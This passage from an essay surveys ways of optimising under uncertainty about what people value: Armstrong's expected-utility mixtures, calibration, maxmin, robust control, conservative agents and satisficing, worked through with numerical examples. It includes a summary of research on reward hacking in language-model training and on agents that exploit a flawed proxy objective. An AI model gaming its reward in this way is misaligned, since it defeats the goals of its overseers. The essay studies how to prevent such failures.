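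The result changes if there are also two compromise squares. One earns 0.7 per turn on the left-hand function and 0.5 on the right-hand one, and the other earns the reverse. The first has a mixture utility of 0.501 × 0.7 + 0.499 × 0.5 ≈ 0.60, which beats 0.501, so the robot goes there. If the two squares instead earn 1.5 on one function and −0.1 on the other, the robot takes the one that earns 1.5 on the left-hand function, for a mixture utility of about 0.70, even though it is slightly worse than nothing on the right-hand function. Whether averaging produces a compromise therefore depends on whether a good one is available.

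Averaging also makes the scale of each function matter, because rescaling one function in a mixture can change the choice, while rescaling a function used alone does not. If the right-hand function awarded 1.01 per turn instead of 1, the original robot would go right, since 0.499 × 1.01 is about 0.504. More seriously, a candidate that can reach enormous values in strange situations may dominate the mixture despite its low probability. Armstrong recommends putting the functions on a common scale first, though he acknowledges that every standard method introduces small distortions.

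He also says that the true utility function must be among the candidates and that the agent must not give it an unduly low probability. No rescaling can satisfy this condition. Learning methods that favour simple functions tend to violate it, because a function that leaves out half of what people care about is simpler than one that includes everything.

### Adding diminishing returns

The robot's two functions are linear, so a tenth year on the left square counts for as much as the first. Armstrong modifies them so that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth 1/(log n + 1). With natural logarithms, the next turn after 1,000 is worth about 0.13. He also gives later turns slightly less weight, so that a best policy exists. Although Armstrong describes these diminishing returns as very weak, the robot then keeps returning to both squares for as long as it runs, whatever positive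 probabilities it gives the two functions.

In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018), Armstrong applies the same idea to a larger problem. The agent knows that people care about 5 particular variables and 100 of another 1,000, but not which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, and a variable's value is the square root of the investment in it, so four times the investment gives twice the value. Armstrong also makes some variables need much more investment than others for the same gain. The figures below come from a simpler version, not from his paper. In this version every variable needs the same investment, so that the best plans can be found by hand.

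An agent whose proxy is the average of the 5 known variables spends 200 on each, raising each to about 14.1, and spends nothing on the rest. A better utility function is the average of all 105 variables that matter. The agent cannot calculate it, but can calculate its expected value, which gives each known variable a weight of 1 and each possible one a weight of 1/10. Under the best plan, an extra unit of money adds the same expected value wherever the agent spends it. It adds 1/(2√x) if spent on a known variable that has x, and 1/10 × 1/(2√y) if spent on a possible one that has y. Setting these equal gives y = x/100. The budget requires 5x + 1,000y = 1,000, so x is about 67 and y is about 0.67.

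A third utility function takes the lowest of the 105 variables instead of their average. Armstrong uses it to express the belief that human value is fragile, meaning a world with plenty of everything except one essential good might be nearly worthless. The agent gains nothing by raising one variable above the others, and it cannot safely neglect any, because each of the 1,000 has a 1 in 10 chance of mattering. It therefore spends just under 1 on every variable.

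| What the agent maximises | Spent on each known variable | Spent on each possible variable | Expected average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 5 known | 200 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 | 67 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three agents maximise with the same budget. Judged by the average, the second does nearly twice as well as the first, and it leaves nothing important at zero. Knowing that about 100 things matter, without knowing which, is enough to produce this improvement.

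The result depends on diminishing returns. If each variable's value equalled the investment in it, a unit of money would always add 1 to utility when spent on a known variable, but only 0.1 in expectation when spent on a possible one. The agent would then spend its whole budget on the known variables, as it did with the naive proxy, even though it had the right probabilities.

The agent's choices also depend on the shape of the returns curve. The square root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so the agent spends something on every variable that has any chance of mattering. Returns of log(1 + investment) are less steep at the start, so an agent with a budget of 40 would spend 8 on each known variable and nothing on the other 1,000. A designer who correctly assumes diminishing returns but misjudges how quickly they set in can still get an agent that ignores most of what people value.

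Compared with the agent that maximises the expected average, the one that maximises the expected minimum raises the lowest variable from 0.82 to 1.00, but it lets the known variables fall from about 8.2 to 1.00. That is worthwhile only if value is as fragile as the function assumes. For cases where it isn't, Armstrong suggests softer versions, such as a function between the average and the minimum. In all these versions, the agent still averages over what might be true. With the minimum, for example, it finds the lowest variable in each possible situation and weights the result by the probability of that situation, whereas the worst-case rules that Armstrong criticises ignore the probabilities.

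### Diminishing returns in trained systems

Utility functions with diminishing returns don't fit the usual way of training a learning system. Developers usually give the system a reward for each step, based only on the current situation and action, and the system learns to maximise the total. With diminishing returns, the value of a step also depends on the rewards already earned. If utility is the square root of total reward, for example, a step that earns 9 adds 3 when the total is zero and only about 0.44 when the total is already 100. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that none of the standard risk-averse utility functions, all of which have diminishing returns, can be written as an ordinary step-by-step reward. One way round this is to include the running total in the system's description of its situation.

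Diminishing returns are easier to add when training a language model, because its answer usually gets a single score at the end. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Gemma2-2B, on scores from a learned reward model. They subtracted a reference answer's score from each answer's score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 5 points more gets about 0.993, and a further 5 points add less than 0.01.

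Another language model then compared the trained model's answers with those of the original model. Adjusted for answer length, the trained model won 0.1 per cent of these comparisons after training on the raw scores and 70.8 per cent after training on the sigmoid rewards. Clipping the scores gave a win rate of zero, perhaps because the limits moved with the running average of the scores and so could rise along with them.

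This is strong evidence that rewards which level off can prevent a severe Goodhart failure, but weaker evidence for Armstrong's explanation. A sigmoid applied to a single score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, so an unlimited search would still find the same top answer. For the same reason, squashing the utility of Neth's agent into the range from 0 to 1 left the agent in the same corner. But in Armstrong's model each variable has its own diminishing returns, and this changes which plan is best. The sigmoid mainly reduces what the system can gain by pushing a high score still higher, relative to the penalty for moving away from the original model. It therefore works partly as a limit on optimisation. Fu and colleagues also attribute much of the benefit to more stable training, and found a smaller effect with a training method less prone to instability.

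### What the designers must know

In Armstrong's example with 1,005 variables, the designers have a complete list of what might matter, know that more of each variable is never worse, and know what each one costs. Armstrong thinks some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For instance, if the designers don't know how many variables matter, they can use a probability distribution over the number. He considers it harder to produce the list. People tend to find new objections to any account of their values when they have time to think, so the agent would need a way to anticipate objections that nobody has raised yet.

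A variable that might be good or bad also poses a problem. If people are equally likely to want it high or low, the two possibilities cancel out in a linear average, and the agent will push the variable wherever its other goals require. The designers could prevent this with a utility function that penalises large departures from the present level in either direction, but they would have to know that such departures are bad.

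Commenters on *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* raise further problems. Spending money on a variable may attract people who divert the money for their own ends, and Armstrong concedes that the model doesn't really deal with such adversaries. It also doesn't deal with values that change over time. An action may also have perverse effects on a variable the agent knows is important, or change how the variables are related. Armstrong replies that designers who expect such a change can include it in the utility function, which would make the agent more conservative. Another commenter doubts that any agent could do the calculation with as many variables as the real world has.

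In *All I know is Goodhart* (2019), Armstrong asks how much an agent could achieve with the least possible information. Suppose it knows its proxy, knows that the proxy may be wrong, and considers every pattern of error exactly as likely as its opposite. The expected hidden loss of every action is then zero, so uncertainty alone does not make the agent cautious, and it maximises the proxy as if it had no doubts.

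In Armstrong's example, a nail factory's proxy counts straight pieces of metal, while true utility is the number of real nails. If the proxy were wrong by the same amount in the opposite direction, true utility would be twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails. If the factory makes 1,000 pieces and no nails, true utility is 0 in the first case and 2,000 in the second, so the average is 1,000, the same as the proxy. But nobody would want the second quantity. People who worry about Goodhart's law expect the proxy to overstate the value of extreme policies, not understate it.

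He expresses this expectation as a condition: by the standard of true utility, maximising the proxy is worse than some default policy. In terms of hidden loss,

extra hidden loss from maximising > extra proxy utility from maximising

The agent discards every pattern of error that violates this condition and averages over the rest. The expected hidden losses no longer cancel out, so the agent stops simply maximising the proxy. The condition becomes stricter as the agent becomes more capable, because the agent can then raise the proxy further above the default, and the hidden loss has to be larger.

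This single fact helps, but Armstrong acknowledges that it is not enough to identify a good utility function. A commenter explains that the condition concerns only the policy that maximises the proxy. If almost any pattern of error is possible, learning that this policy is bad tells the agent little about the others, and it may move to a very different policy that exploits the proxy in another way. Another commenter adds that someone who knows the proxy omits a valuable good may still not know when to stop, because that depends on how scarce the resources are.

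Designers need not supply everything at the start. Marklund and colleagues proved that fixing a safe objective in advance can require a prohibitive amount of information. They suggest that agents keep updating the objective from feedback, answers to their questions and observations of what people want. The agent can then act on a mixture that improves over time, though it still has to make good choices before the answers arrive.

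### The hundred plans

In the hundred-plan example, the corrected value of a plan is its score minus its expected hidden loss. Suppose the hospital believes that the top plan has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the hidden loss of 1,000, and that the other 99 plans share the remaining 50 per cent equally. The top plan is worth 100 − 500 = −400. Plan 99 has about a 0.5 per cent chance, so it is worth about 99 − 5 = 94. Every lower plan has the same expected loss and a lower score, so the hospital takes plan 99.

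In case B, where the top plan has the loss, plan 99 gives the hospital a true utility of 99, the highest available. In case A, where a randomly chosen plan has the loss, plan 99 gives 89 on average, only 1 less than maximising the proxy. Because the hospital gives up so little by avoiding the top plan, almost any evidence against that plan is enough. The chance that the top plan hides the loss would be 1 per cent if the loss were equally likely to be in any plan, and the hospital prefers plan 99 once that chance exceeds about 1.1 per cent.

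A hospital with a vaguer suspicion chooses a plan further down the list. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the loss is among the top ten plans, and considers each of the ten equally likely. The top plan is worth 100 − 50 = 50 in expectation, while plan 90, the best one outside the group, is worth about 84. The hospital therefore chooses plan 90, as it might have done under a rule that limited its search.

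| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 90 | −900 |
| Copy ordinary practice | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Maximise expected utility, suspecting the top plan | 89 | 99 |
| Maximise expected utility, suspecting the top ten | 80 | 90 |

Both versions of the third approach do much better than copying in either case, and far better than maximising the proxy in case B, because the hospital suspected the right part of the list. If the loss were in plan 99 instead, the hospital that suspected only the top plan would get −901, while one that maximised the proxy would get 100. The hospital that suspected the top ten would still get 90, but it would get −910 if the loss were in plan 90.

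## Testing whether the beliefs about the utility function are good enough

The hospital that was suspicious of only the top plan maximised expected utility correctly in both cases, but it ended up with 99 when its beliefs were right and −901 when they were wrong. Anyone who models the uncertainty therefore needs a way to check such beliefs, and a policy for when the check is inconclusive.

### Ideal beliefs and estimated beliefs

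*AISC team report* begins with an agent with ideal beliefs, which start from a well-specified prior and include everything the agent knows, explicitly or implicitly. Like the corrected estimates in the previous section, this agent's estimates are right on average even for the option it picks, so maximising expected utility is the best it can do with what it knows.

A real agent can only approximate these beliefs, because priors are hard to specify and exact updating takes too much computation. It therefore still maximises a proxy for the right objective, which was the original problem. The AI Safety Camp team calls this a second-level Goodhart's law. The agent could add a probability distribution over the ways its beliefs might be wrong, but it would have to approximate that distribution too. The team doubts that further levels help, because if averaging over possible mistakes in its beliefs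 would improve them, the agent must have formed them badly to begin with. The team still hopes that one level of Bayesian reasoning leaves a smaller error than none.

The normally distributed proxy shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent has 1,000 options whose true utility has a standard deviation of 1. The errors in their scores have a standard deviation of 1 for half the options and 2 for the other half. The agent believes the figure is 1 for all of them, so it halves every score, when it should divide the noisier half's scores by five. It will nearly always pick one of the noisier options, with a true utility of about 1.4 on average, although the best-scoring of the others averages about 2.1. The team simulated a similar mixture of "safe" and "unsafe" actions. An agent that knew which were which could avoid the unsafe ones, but when the agent didn't know, expected true utility fell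 at the highest scores.

Options with middling scores can be dangerous too. In another of the team's examples, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and expected true utility rises and falls several times as the score increases. An agent that assumed the errors followed a single bell curve would misjudge these options as well as the extreme ones.

### Checking the estimates against a record

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski asks that an agent's estimates be calibrated, meaning that options it values at 0.9 turn out to be worth 0.9 on average, and likewise for every other value. In one of his examples, options with estimates above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner lowers those estimates, so it might then choose a different option, one with an estimate of 0.989.

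Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration. The argument that a Bayesian cannot expect to be disappointed assumes that the prior is right. With a poor prior, an agent can keep overestimating even though it updates each time an estimate turns out too high. For this reason, Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning solves regressional Goodhart. He thinks calibrated learning does better, though it gives little protection against extremal Goodhart, because it can correct only errors that have occurred often enough to appear in the record.

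In the hundred-plan example, raising the top plan's chance of hiding the loss from 1 per cent to just over 1.1 per cent is enough to change the result in case B from −900 to 99. To tell 1 per cent from 1.1 per cent with reasonable confidence, the hospital would need a record of the results of about 40,000 comparable top-scoring plans. The hospital gives up so little by avoiding the top plan that a slight suspicion is reason enough to do it, but it has to get that suspicion from somewhere other than its record.

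An agent without a long record can still allow for the number of options it has compared. Particle physicists make such a correction when they look for a signal at many energies, because one of the measurements is likely to look impressive by chance. They call this the look-elsewhere effect. Among 40 options whose estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, about one estimate will be two or more standard deviations too high, so the agent can subtract two standard deviations of error from each estimate before it chooses. For 200,000 options, it would subtract about 4.4 standard deviations. The agent should count only options that have a realistic chance of coming first, and fewer still if their errors are correlated.

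To make this correction, the agent must know how reliable each expected value is. A fair coin toss between 0 and 100 has an expected utility of 50, and the agent might also estimate 50 for an option it knows little about. It reduces only the second figure, because only that one can be an overestimate. The agent therefore treats ignorance of the probabilities differently from ordinary risk, which the standard theory does not do. Unlike shrinkage, the correction doesn't need a prior for how good options usually are, but it does need the right error distribution. If the errors have a heavy tail, a correction of 4.4 standard deviations may be far too small.

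### When none of the candidates is right

Bayesian methods often rely on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the agent's hypotheses is true. Demski thinks this is unrealistic, because the agent is a small part of the world it is trying to describe. He also doubts that people have a true utility function for the agent to find. He warns that without realizability, the agent's beliefs may never settle, no matter how much evidence it gathers.

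Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out when this happens in a simple case. Their agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and has two models of what each action earns, neither of which need be right. In each period it draws one of the models at random, according to its current probabilities, and takes the action which that model recommends. It then updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. Suppose that a firm has two models of its weekly earnings. According to the first, a high price earns 10 and a low price 6, and according to the second it is the other way round. What happens depends on the true earnings:

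| True earnings (high price, low price) | Effect of the evidence | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 7 | Sales at either price support the first model | The firm settles on the high price, which is right |
| 9 and 9.5 | Sales at each price support the model that recommends it | The firm settles on one price, which may be the wrong one |
| 7 and 7.5 | Sales at each price count against the model that recommends it | The firm switches between the prices for ever |

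In the second row, a firm that happens to settle on the high price loses 0.5 a week forever, while the evidence seems to confirm its choice. In the third, it loses the same amount whenever it returns to the high price. The firm can at least see its earnings, whereas an agent learning what people value sees only their feedback, which may be wrong in the same ways as the agent's models.

Armstrong replied to Demski that he agrees realizability is needed and plans to guarantee it by definition. He would specify a process that turns observations of people into a utility function, and define the right function as whatever that process produces. The right function is then among the candidates, provided the set is large enough. Demski answered that a method that didn't assume realizability would probably be more robust, partly because a large enough set may not be achievable in practice. Armstrong's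 definition also leaves open whether people would be content with what the process produces.

A commenter on the same post proposes a weaker requirement. The candidates need not include people's actual preferences, as long as every plan those preferences would veto is also vetoed by some candidate. The commenter also describes a way to look for missing vetoes. Suppose someone has a pet alien whose wishes they only partly understand, and they think of an unusual treat that it ought to love. Before offering the treat, they should try to construct a hypothesis that fits everything they have seen of the alien and on which the treat kills it. If they can, they have found a missing candidate. This is probably the most practical test in the exchange, but it helps only if the agent takes the new candidate's veto into account.

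### Candidates that the others outvote

A maximiser of mixture utility may ignore such a veto. Suppose every candidate function runs from 0 to 1 and the true one has weight w. A plan that scores 0 on the true function and 1 on all the others has a mixture utility of 1 − w, while a plan with the opposite scores has a mixture utility of w. If the agent must choose between these two plans, it picks the first whenever w is below 1/2. Demski concludes that only a weight above 1/2 guarantees the true function any consideration. A candidate's weight sets the rate at which the agent trades that candidate's gains against the others', but does not guarantee that any resources go towards satisfying it.

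He illustrates the point with an agent that gives paperclips and staples each a 50 per cent chance of being what matters. Like Armstrong's robot, it compromises only if a good compromise is available. It might invent a "stapleclip" that does both jobs, but if a stapleclip takes more than twice as much wire as a paperclip or a staple, the agent does better in expectation by putting all its wire into one of the two original products.

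The commenter Demski was replying to was thinking of a different kind of uncertainty, about which of several measures is causally connected to the goal. In a hospital, for example, good care tends to raise patient satisfaction, reduce readmissions and shorten recovery, while a trick that improves one of these measures usually does nothing for the others. Averaging the measures therefore favours good care over such tricks. This is a good reason to use several measures when they are all effects of the same cause, but paperclips and staples have no common cause.

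Armstrong himself replies that the threshold of 1/2 applies only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. Suppose two candidate utility functions have weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and compete for a fixed budget. If each is linear in what the agent spends on it, the second gets everything. If each is the square root of that spending, the first gets about 31 per cent of the budget and reaches 55 per cent of its maximum. But this protection weakens quickly as the weight falls. At 0.01, the first candidate gets about one ten-thousandth of the budget and reaches only 1 per cent of its maximum.

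Demski mentions an alternative that avoids reducing any candidate to zero where possible. The agent raises each function to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. Maximising this product is the same as maximising the weighted average of the functions' logarithms, so it amounts to adding very steep diminishing returns. In the budget example with linear functions, each candidate gets a share equal to its weight, even if the weight is 0.01. Demski expects the proposal to have problems of its own. One is that an absurd candidate gets the same protection as a sensible one, so the agent must be careful about which functions it admits.

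Demski prefers an argument that doesn't rely on assumptions about resources. All the plausible candidate utility functions have to fit the same evidence, so they should give similar scores to most ordinary plans. But their scores can differ widely on unusual plans, of which there are many more. Some of these plans will score extremely well on most of the candidates and terribly on a few, and a search for the highest average score is likely to find them. Another participant in the discussion thinks the agent would stop and ask its overseer when the scores differed so much. Demski accepts this for moderately capable agents, but argues that eventually further questions will not be worth asking, or no available evidence will separate the remaining candidates. The agent will then optimise whatever mixture of candidates is left.

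### Acting on the worst case

People who distrust their probabilities may refuse to average at all. Economists have studied this attitude mainly for agents who know their utility function but not the state of the world. The same decision rules also apply to an unknown utility function if we count the true function as part of the state.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) introduces the subject with the classic motivating example, Ellsberg's urn. The urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities can justify both preferences, because the first implies that black has a probability below 1/3 and the second implies that it is above 1/3. But both preferences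 have an obvious reason, because in each case people choose the bet whose odds they know.

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave this rationale a mathematical form in 1989, called maxmin expected utility. The agent has a set C of probability distributions and values an action f at

V(f) = lowest expected utility of f under any distribution in C

It then takes the action with the highest V. If the urn can hold anywhere from 0 to 60 black balls, a bet on red is worth 1/3, a bet on black 0, a bet on "black or yellow" 2/3, and a bet on "red or yellow" 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that an agent follows this rule exactly when its preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. One condition is that if the agent is indifferent between two actions, it likes hedging with a mixture of them at least as much as taking either one.

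Maxmin ignores everything outside C and treats everything inside it equally. Formenti describes a gentler rule, smooth ambiguity, which keeps a probability for each model but applies diminishing returns to the expected utilities before averaging them. If the hospital gives case B a 4 per cent chance, maximising the proxy is worth 50.4 on average, against 40.5 for copying ordinary practice. A hospital with steep enough diminishing returns would still copy, because copying gives 40.5 in both cases. This is close to what Armstrong recommends, except that here the diminishing returns express a dislike of not knowing which model is right, rather than a belief about what is valuable.

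All these rules assume that the truth is in the set. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2022) separates three kinds of uncertainty. Risk is uncertainty about outcomes when the model is known, ambiguity is uncertainty about which model in a set is right, and misspecification is the possibility that all of them are wrong. In the hundred-plan example, the 1 in 100 chance in case A is risk, and not knowing whether case A or case B holds is ambiguity. Misspecification would include a second bad plan that nobody has imagined.

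Robust control, a method that economists adapted from engineering, addresses misspecification by starting from one reference model q and allowing for others near it. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, relate it to a game against an imaginary opponent who distorts the model to hurt the agent. In one version, the opponent pays for each distortion in proportion to its KL divergence from q:

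V(f) = minimum over p of [ expected utility of f under p + λ × KL(p, q) ]

A low λ puts only a small penalty on distortions of the reference model, which makes the agent more cautious. With λ at 500, the hospital deducts 31 points for a 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000, instead of 10. It would therefore prefer a plan it knew to be safe, with a score of 70, to the top plan in case A, which has an expected utility of 90. With λ at 200, it deducts 181 points. But if every plan has the same 1 per cent risk in the reference model, the rule lowers all their scores equally, and a hospital choosing a single plan still takes the top one.

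*Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. The agent has a set of models that it takes seriously, surrounded by a "protective belt" of others, each penalised by its distance from the nearest serious model. If the penalty outside the set is infinite, the decision rule reduces to maxmin. The paper derives the rule from conditions on preferences, so it has the same kind of justification as maxmin, but it doesn't assume that the truth is in the set. When KL divergence measures the distance, however, the penalty is infinite for any model that allows an event all the serious models rule out. The belt therefore protects the agent if it misjudges the probability of a loss it has thought of, but not if it gives the loss no probability at all.

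How concerned an agent should be that its models are wrong could depend on how well they have done so far. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025), the agent's concern falls when a model explains past observations well. Depending on how quickly unexplained evidence raises that concern, the agent ends up behaving like an expected utility maximiser, a maxmin agent or a user of robust control. This seems sensible for predicting prices or demand. It could be dangerous with a proxy that fails only at extreme scores, because the proxy will fit ordinary observations perfectly and the agent's concern will fade just before it reaches the scores where the proxy fails.

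### An agent that respects precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) presents a worst-case agent meant to avoid harms that nobody knows how to describe. The agent ranks its models of the world by probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fraction β of its beliefs, say 95 per cent. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It lets a mentor, such as a human, choose instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better or when every policy has a worst case of zero.

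They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. They also prove that, if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Their argument uses a model that matches the real world until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event happens, this model and the true model make the same predictions, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. A high enough β therefore brings this model into the set. The worst-case reward for causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

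The same argument shows that the probability of the guarantee failing is at most (1 − β) divided by the initial probability of the model that predicts disaster. If that initial probability is 1 in 10,000 and the designers will accept a 1 per cent chance of failure, β must be at least 0.999999. The agent must then consider a vast number of models, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that nobody could compute its choices except for very simple sets of models. They also assume realizability, meaning that the true world is in the agent's set of models. Including every world that a computer program could simulate makes this assumption much safer than usual, but it also makes the agent's choices impossible to compute.

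The agent can improve on its mentor where the improvement is familiar. In one of the paper's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the agent is, it chooses heads more than half of the time in the long run. But it avoids anything novel, whether good or bad.

### Turning caution into a prior

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues that any good reason for caution can go into the mixture, and this challenge applies to every one of these rules. He compares a mixture with a rule that maximises the lowest of the candidate functions. Suppose that only one of a trillion trillion variables is essential, but it could be any of them. Under the mixture, a large enough gain can justify losing any one variable, because the risk that it is the essential one is tiny. The minimum rule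 doesn't allow any of them to fall, whatever the gain.

Armstrong's mixture can tolerate some mistakes. Miscounting the essential variables changes only the size of some penalties. Treating an essential variable as tradeable against others is much worse, because the agent may then sacrifice it. Armstrong concedes that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, so a crude cautious rule could be safer in practice. He also says his argument is not fully proven.

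Economic theory gives him some support. Hansen and Sargent explain that, under fairly general conditions, a maxmin plan also maximises expected utility for one particular prior, the worst-case prior. They quote the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1952 that a worst-case solution is reasonable only if this prior is reasonable too. A cautious person can therefore calculate the prior that would justify their caution and ask whether they believe it.

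This is easy to do for the hundred plans. Suppose the hospital knows only that one plan has a hidden loss of 1,000. If it must choose a single plan, the worst case for each is its score minus 1,000, so maxmin chooses the top plan and offers no protection. If it can choose at random, it gets the best worst case by drawing one of the top 45 plans with equal probability, much as a quantilizer would. Their average score is 78, and the loss occurs at most one time in 45, so the hospital gets at least 78 − 1,000/45 ≈ 55.8 on average. The worst-case prior gives the top plan a 4.4 per cent chance of having the hidden loss, and this chance falls by 0.1 percentage points with each step down the list, reaching zero below plan 56. Many people who worry about Goodhart's law would accept such a moderate belief, so the rule passes Good's test.

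But the prior alone does not reproduce the protection. A hospital with exactly these beliefs values each of the top 45 plans at 55.8, so it has no reason to prefer a random draw to the top plan, which gets −900 in case B. The difference between drawing at random and taking the top plan matters most when someone else chooses where the loss falls. A comment on Armstrong's post gives the example of a driver who must choose a route after an opponent has laid a limited number of landmines, some of them duds. Ordinary expected utility is enough if the driver can predict, even roughly, where the mines are. But if the opponent can predict the driver, any fixed route will be mined, so the driver should choose at random, with odds that make the opponent's best reply as harmless as possible. The commenter points out that this looks very similar to the minimum rule that Armstrong rejects.

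Demski makes the same point about adversarial Goodhart, and adds that such reasoning need not conflict with Bayesian principles. Suppose the driver chooses between rules instead of routes, and believes that the opponent will learn the rule but not the result of any random draw it uses. Maximising expected utility then favours a random rule. So Armstrong can include the opponent in the mixture, but only if the agent models how the opponent responds to the agent's way of choosing, rather than only averaging over the possible positions of the mines.

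The last column below gives each rule's result if the loss is in the plan where it would hurt that rule most:

| Rule | Case A | Case B | Worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected utility, giving the top plan a 1% chance of the loss | 90 | −900 | −900 |
| Maximise expected utility, giving the top plan a 1.2% chance of the loss | 89 | 99 | −901 |
| Copy ordinary practice | 40.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
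| Maxmin, choosing a single plan | 90 | −900 | −900 |
| Maxmin, choosing at random | 68 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Random maxmin does better than copying ordinary practice in every column, and it doesn't require the hospital to guess where the loss is. It scores 22 points below the best result in case A and 43 below the best in case B. Its advantage over copying also depends on the hospital being right that only one plan is bad. If the top ten plans each hid a loss of 1,000, random maxmin would average −144, compared with −49.5 for copying.

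## Setting a good-enough level and stopping the search there

To use random maxmin, the hospital had to know how large the hidden loss was and how many plans had one. Satisficing requires less knowledge. The hospital decides what score would be good enough, looks through the plans, and stops when it finds one that reaches that score. Whether this protects the hospital depends on details that the term "satisficing" doesn't specify, above all which plan the hospital takes when several are good enough.

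### Simon's rule

The idea comes from Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon saw no evidence that people facing complicated choices do the calculations that expected utility theory requires, so he looked for a rule they could follow. He replaced the full utility function with one that has only two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. In his example, someone selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory, and this threshold is the seller's aspiration level. The seller considers offers as they arrive and accepts the first that reaches it. The level changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are not.

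Stopping the search at a good-enough option can save a great deal of work. Simon estimated that the next sixteen moves from a mid-game chess position could go about 10^24 ways. By looking for a clearly winning line instead of the best one, he cut the number he had to examine to fewer than 100.

Simon gave two replies to the objection that a seller who would accept $16,000 would still rather have $25,000. The seller may never have both offers at once, because they often have to answer one before the next arrives. The extra money may also be worth little to the seller. In that case, the two-valued function approximates a utility function with steeply diminishing returns, and satisficing becomes a crude version of what Armstrong recommends.

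When outcomes are uncertain, Simon's rule accepts an option only if all its possible outcomes are satisfactory. The rule can still select a risky option. Michael Byron's introduction to *Satisficing and Maximizing* (2004) gives the example of a gambler with $10 who can bet on a horse at 4 to 1, bet on a long shot at 24 to 1, or not bet. The gambler would be satisfied with winning more than $100, and also with losing the $10, since that would mean having had a chance at a large prize. A small win or no bet would be unsatisfactory. The rule therefore selects the long shot, the only option whose outcomes are all satisfactory.

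### Where the level comes from

In an appendix, Simon shows how a seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best aspiration level for each day. It equals the price the seller would expect to get by refusing today's offers and choosing optimally afterwards. Suppose one offer arrives each day, every price between $10,000 and $20,000 is equally likely, and the seller has to take the last offer. The last offer averages $15,000, so the day before, the seller should accept anything higher. Half of the time the seller will accept that day's offer and get $17,500 on average, and otherwise the seller will wait and get $15,000 on average. The expected price is therefore $16,250, which is the right level two days before the end. The right level three days before is about $16,950.

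Someone who follows these levels looks like a satisficer but is maximising the expected price. Simon thought that few sellers have the necessary information. Most start high, watch the offers and adjust the level without calculating any probabilities. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) reviews research showing that used-car dealers do something similar. Nearly all the dealers studied set a high initial price and lowered it at fixed intervals until the car sold. Two almost identical cars at the same dealership can therefore have different prices if one has been there longer.

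The economist Reinhard Selten, who extended Simon's theory to several goals at once, acknowledged that the theory doesn't explain where the first aspiration level comes from. *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (2026) quotes this admission and describes a study of 98 programs that students wrote to solve two economic problems. The students were graded on performance and could use as much computation as they liked, but none of their programs calculated the exact optimum. Judges found that about three-quarters of the programs followed the pattern Selten described, which includes stopping at a satisfactory value and lowering the target when necessary. People evidently find this method natural, but the study doesn't show that their targets were good.

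An agent that learns by trial and error also needs a suitable level. Risk-sensitive satisficing, an algorithm for choosing repeatedly among the same options, gives each option the value

share of past trials × (average reward − aspiration level)

and takes the option with the highest value. When every option falls short of the level, this favours those the agent has tried least. The agent stops exploring, as *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains, as soon as it finds an option above the level.

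Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, add the aspiration level to this value and get a formula much like the one for shrinkage:

estimate = level + share of past trials × (average reward − level)

The aspiration level replaces the prior mean. Suppose the level is 0.8 and an option has earned 0.5 on average. If that option accounts for half of all trials, its estimate is 0.65. If the agent then tries only other options until this share falls to a tenth, the estimate rises to 0.77, although the agent has learned nothing new about the option. An agent with an unattainable level therefore keeps returning to options it had abandoned and never settles. In simulations, adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced the losses.

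Shinriki and colleagues define the best level as the midpoint between the highest and second-highest average rewards. Only the best option reaches that level, so satisficing becomes the same as optimising. But someone worried about a faulty proxy doesn't want to find the option with the highest score, and Simon's advice to raise the level after easy successes is risky for them. If a hospital easily finds plans that score 80, it has learned that high scores are common, but it still doesn't know whether those scores reflect how good the plans are.

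### Four rules with one name

People use "satisficing" for at least four different rules. With a level of 80, they are:

- **First acceptable option:** search in some order and take the first option that scores at least 80.
- **Threshold:** take any option whose expected utility is at least 80.
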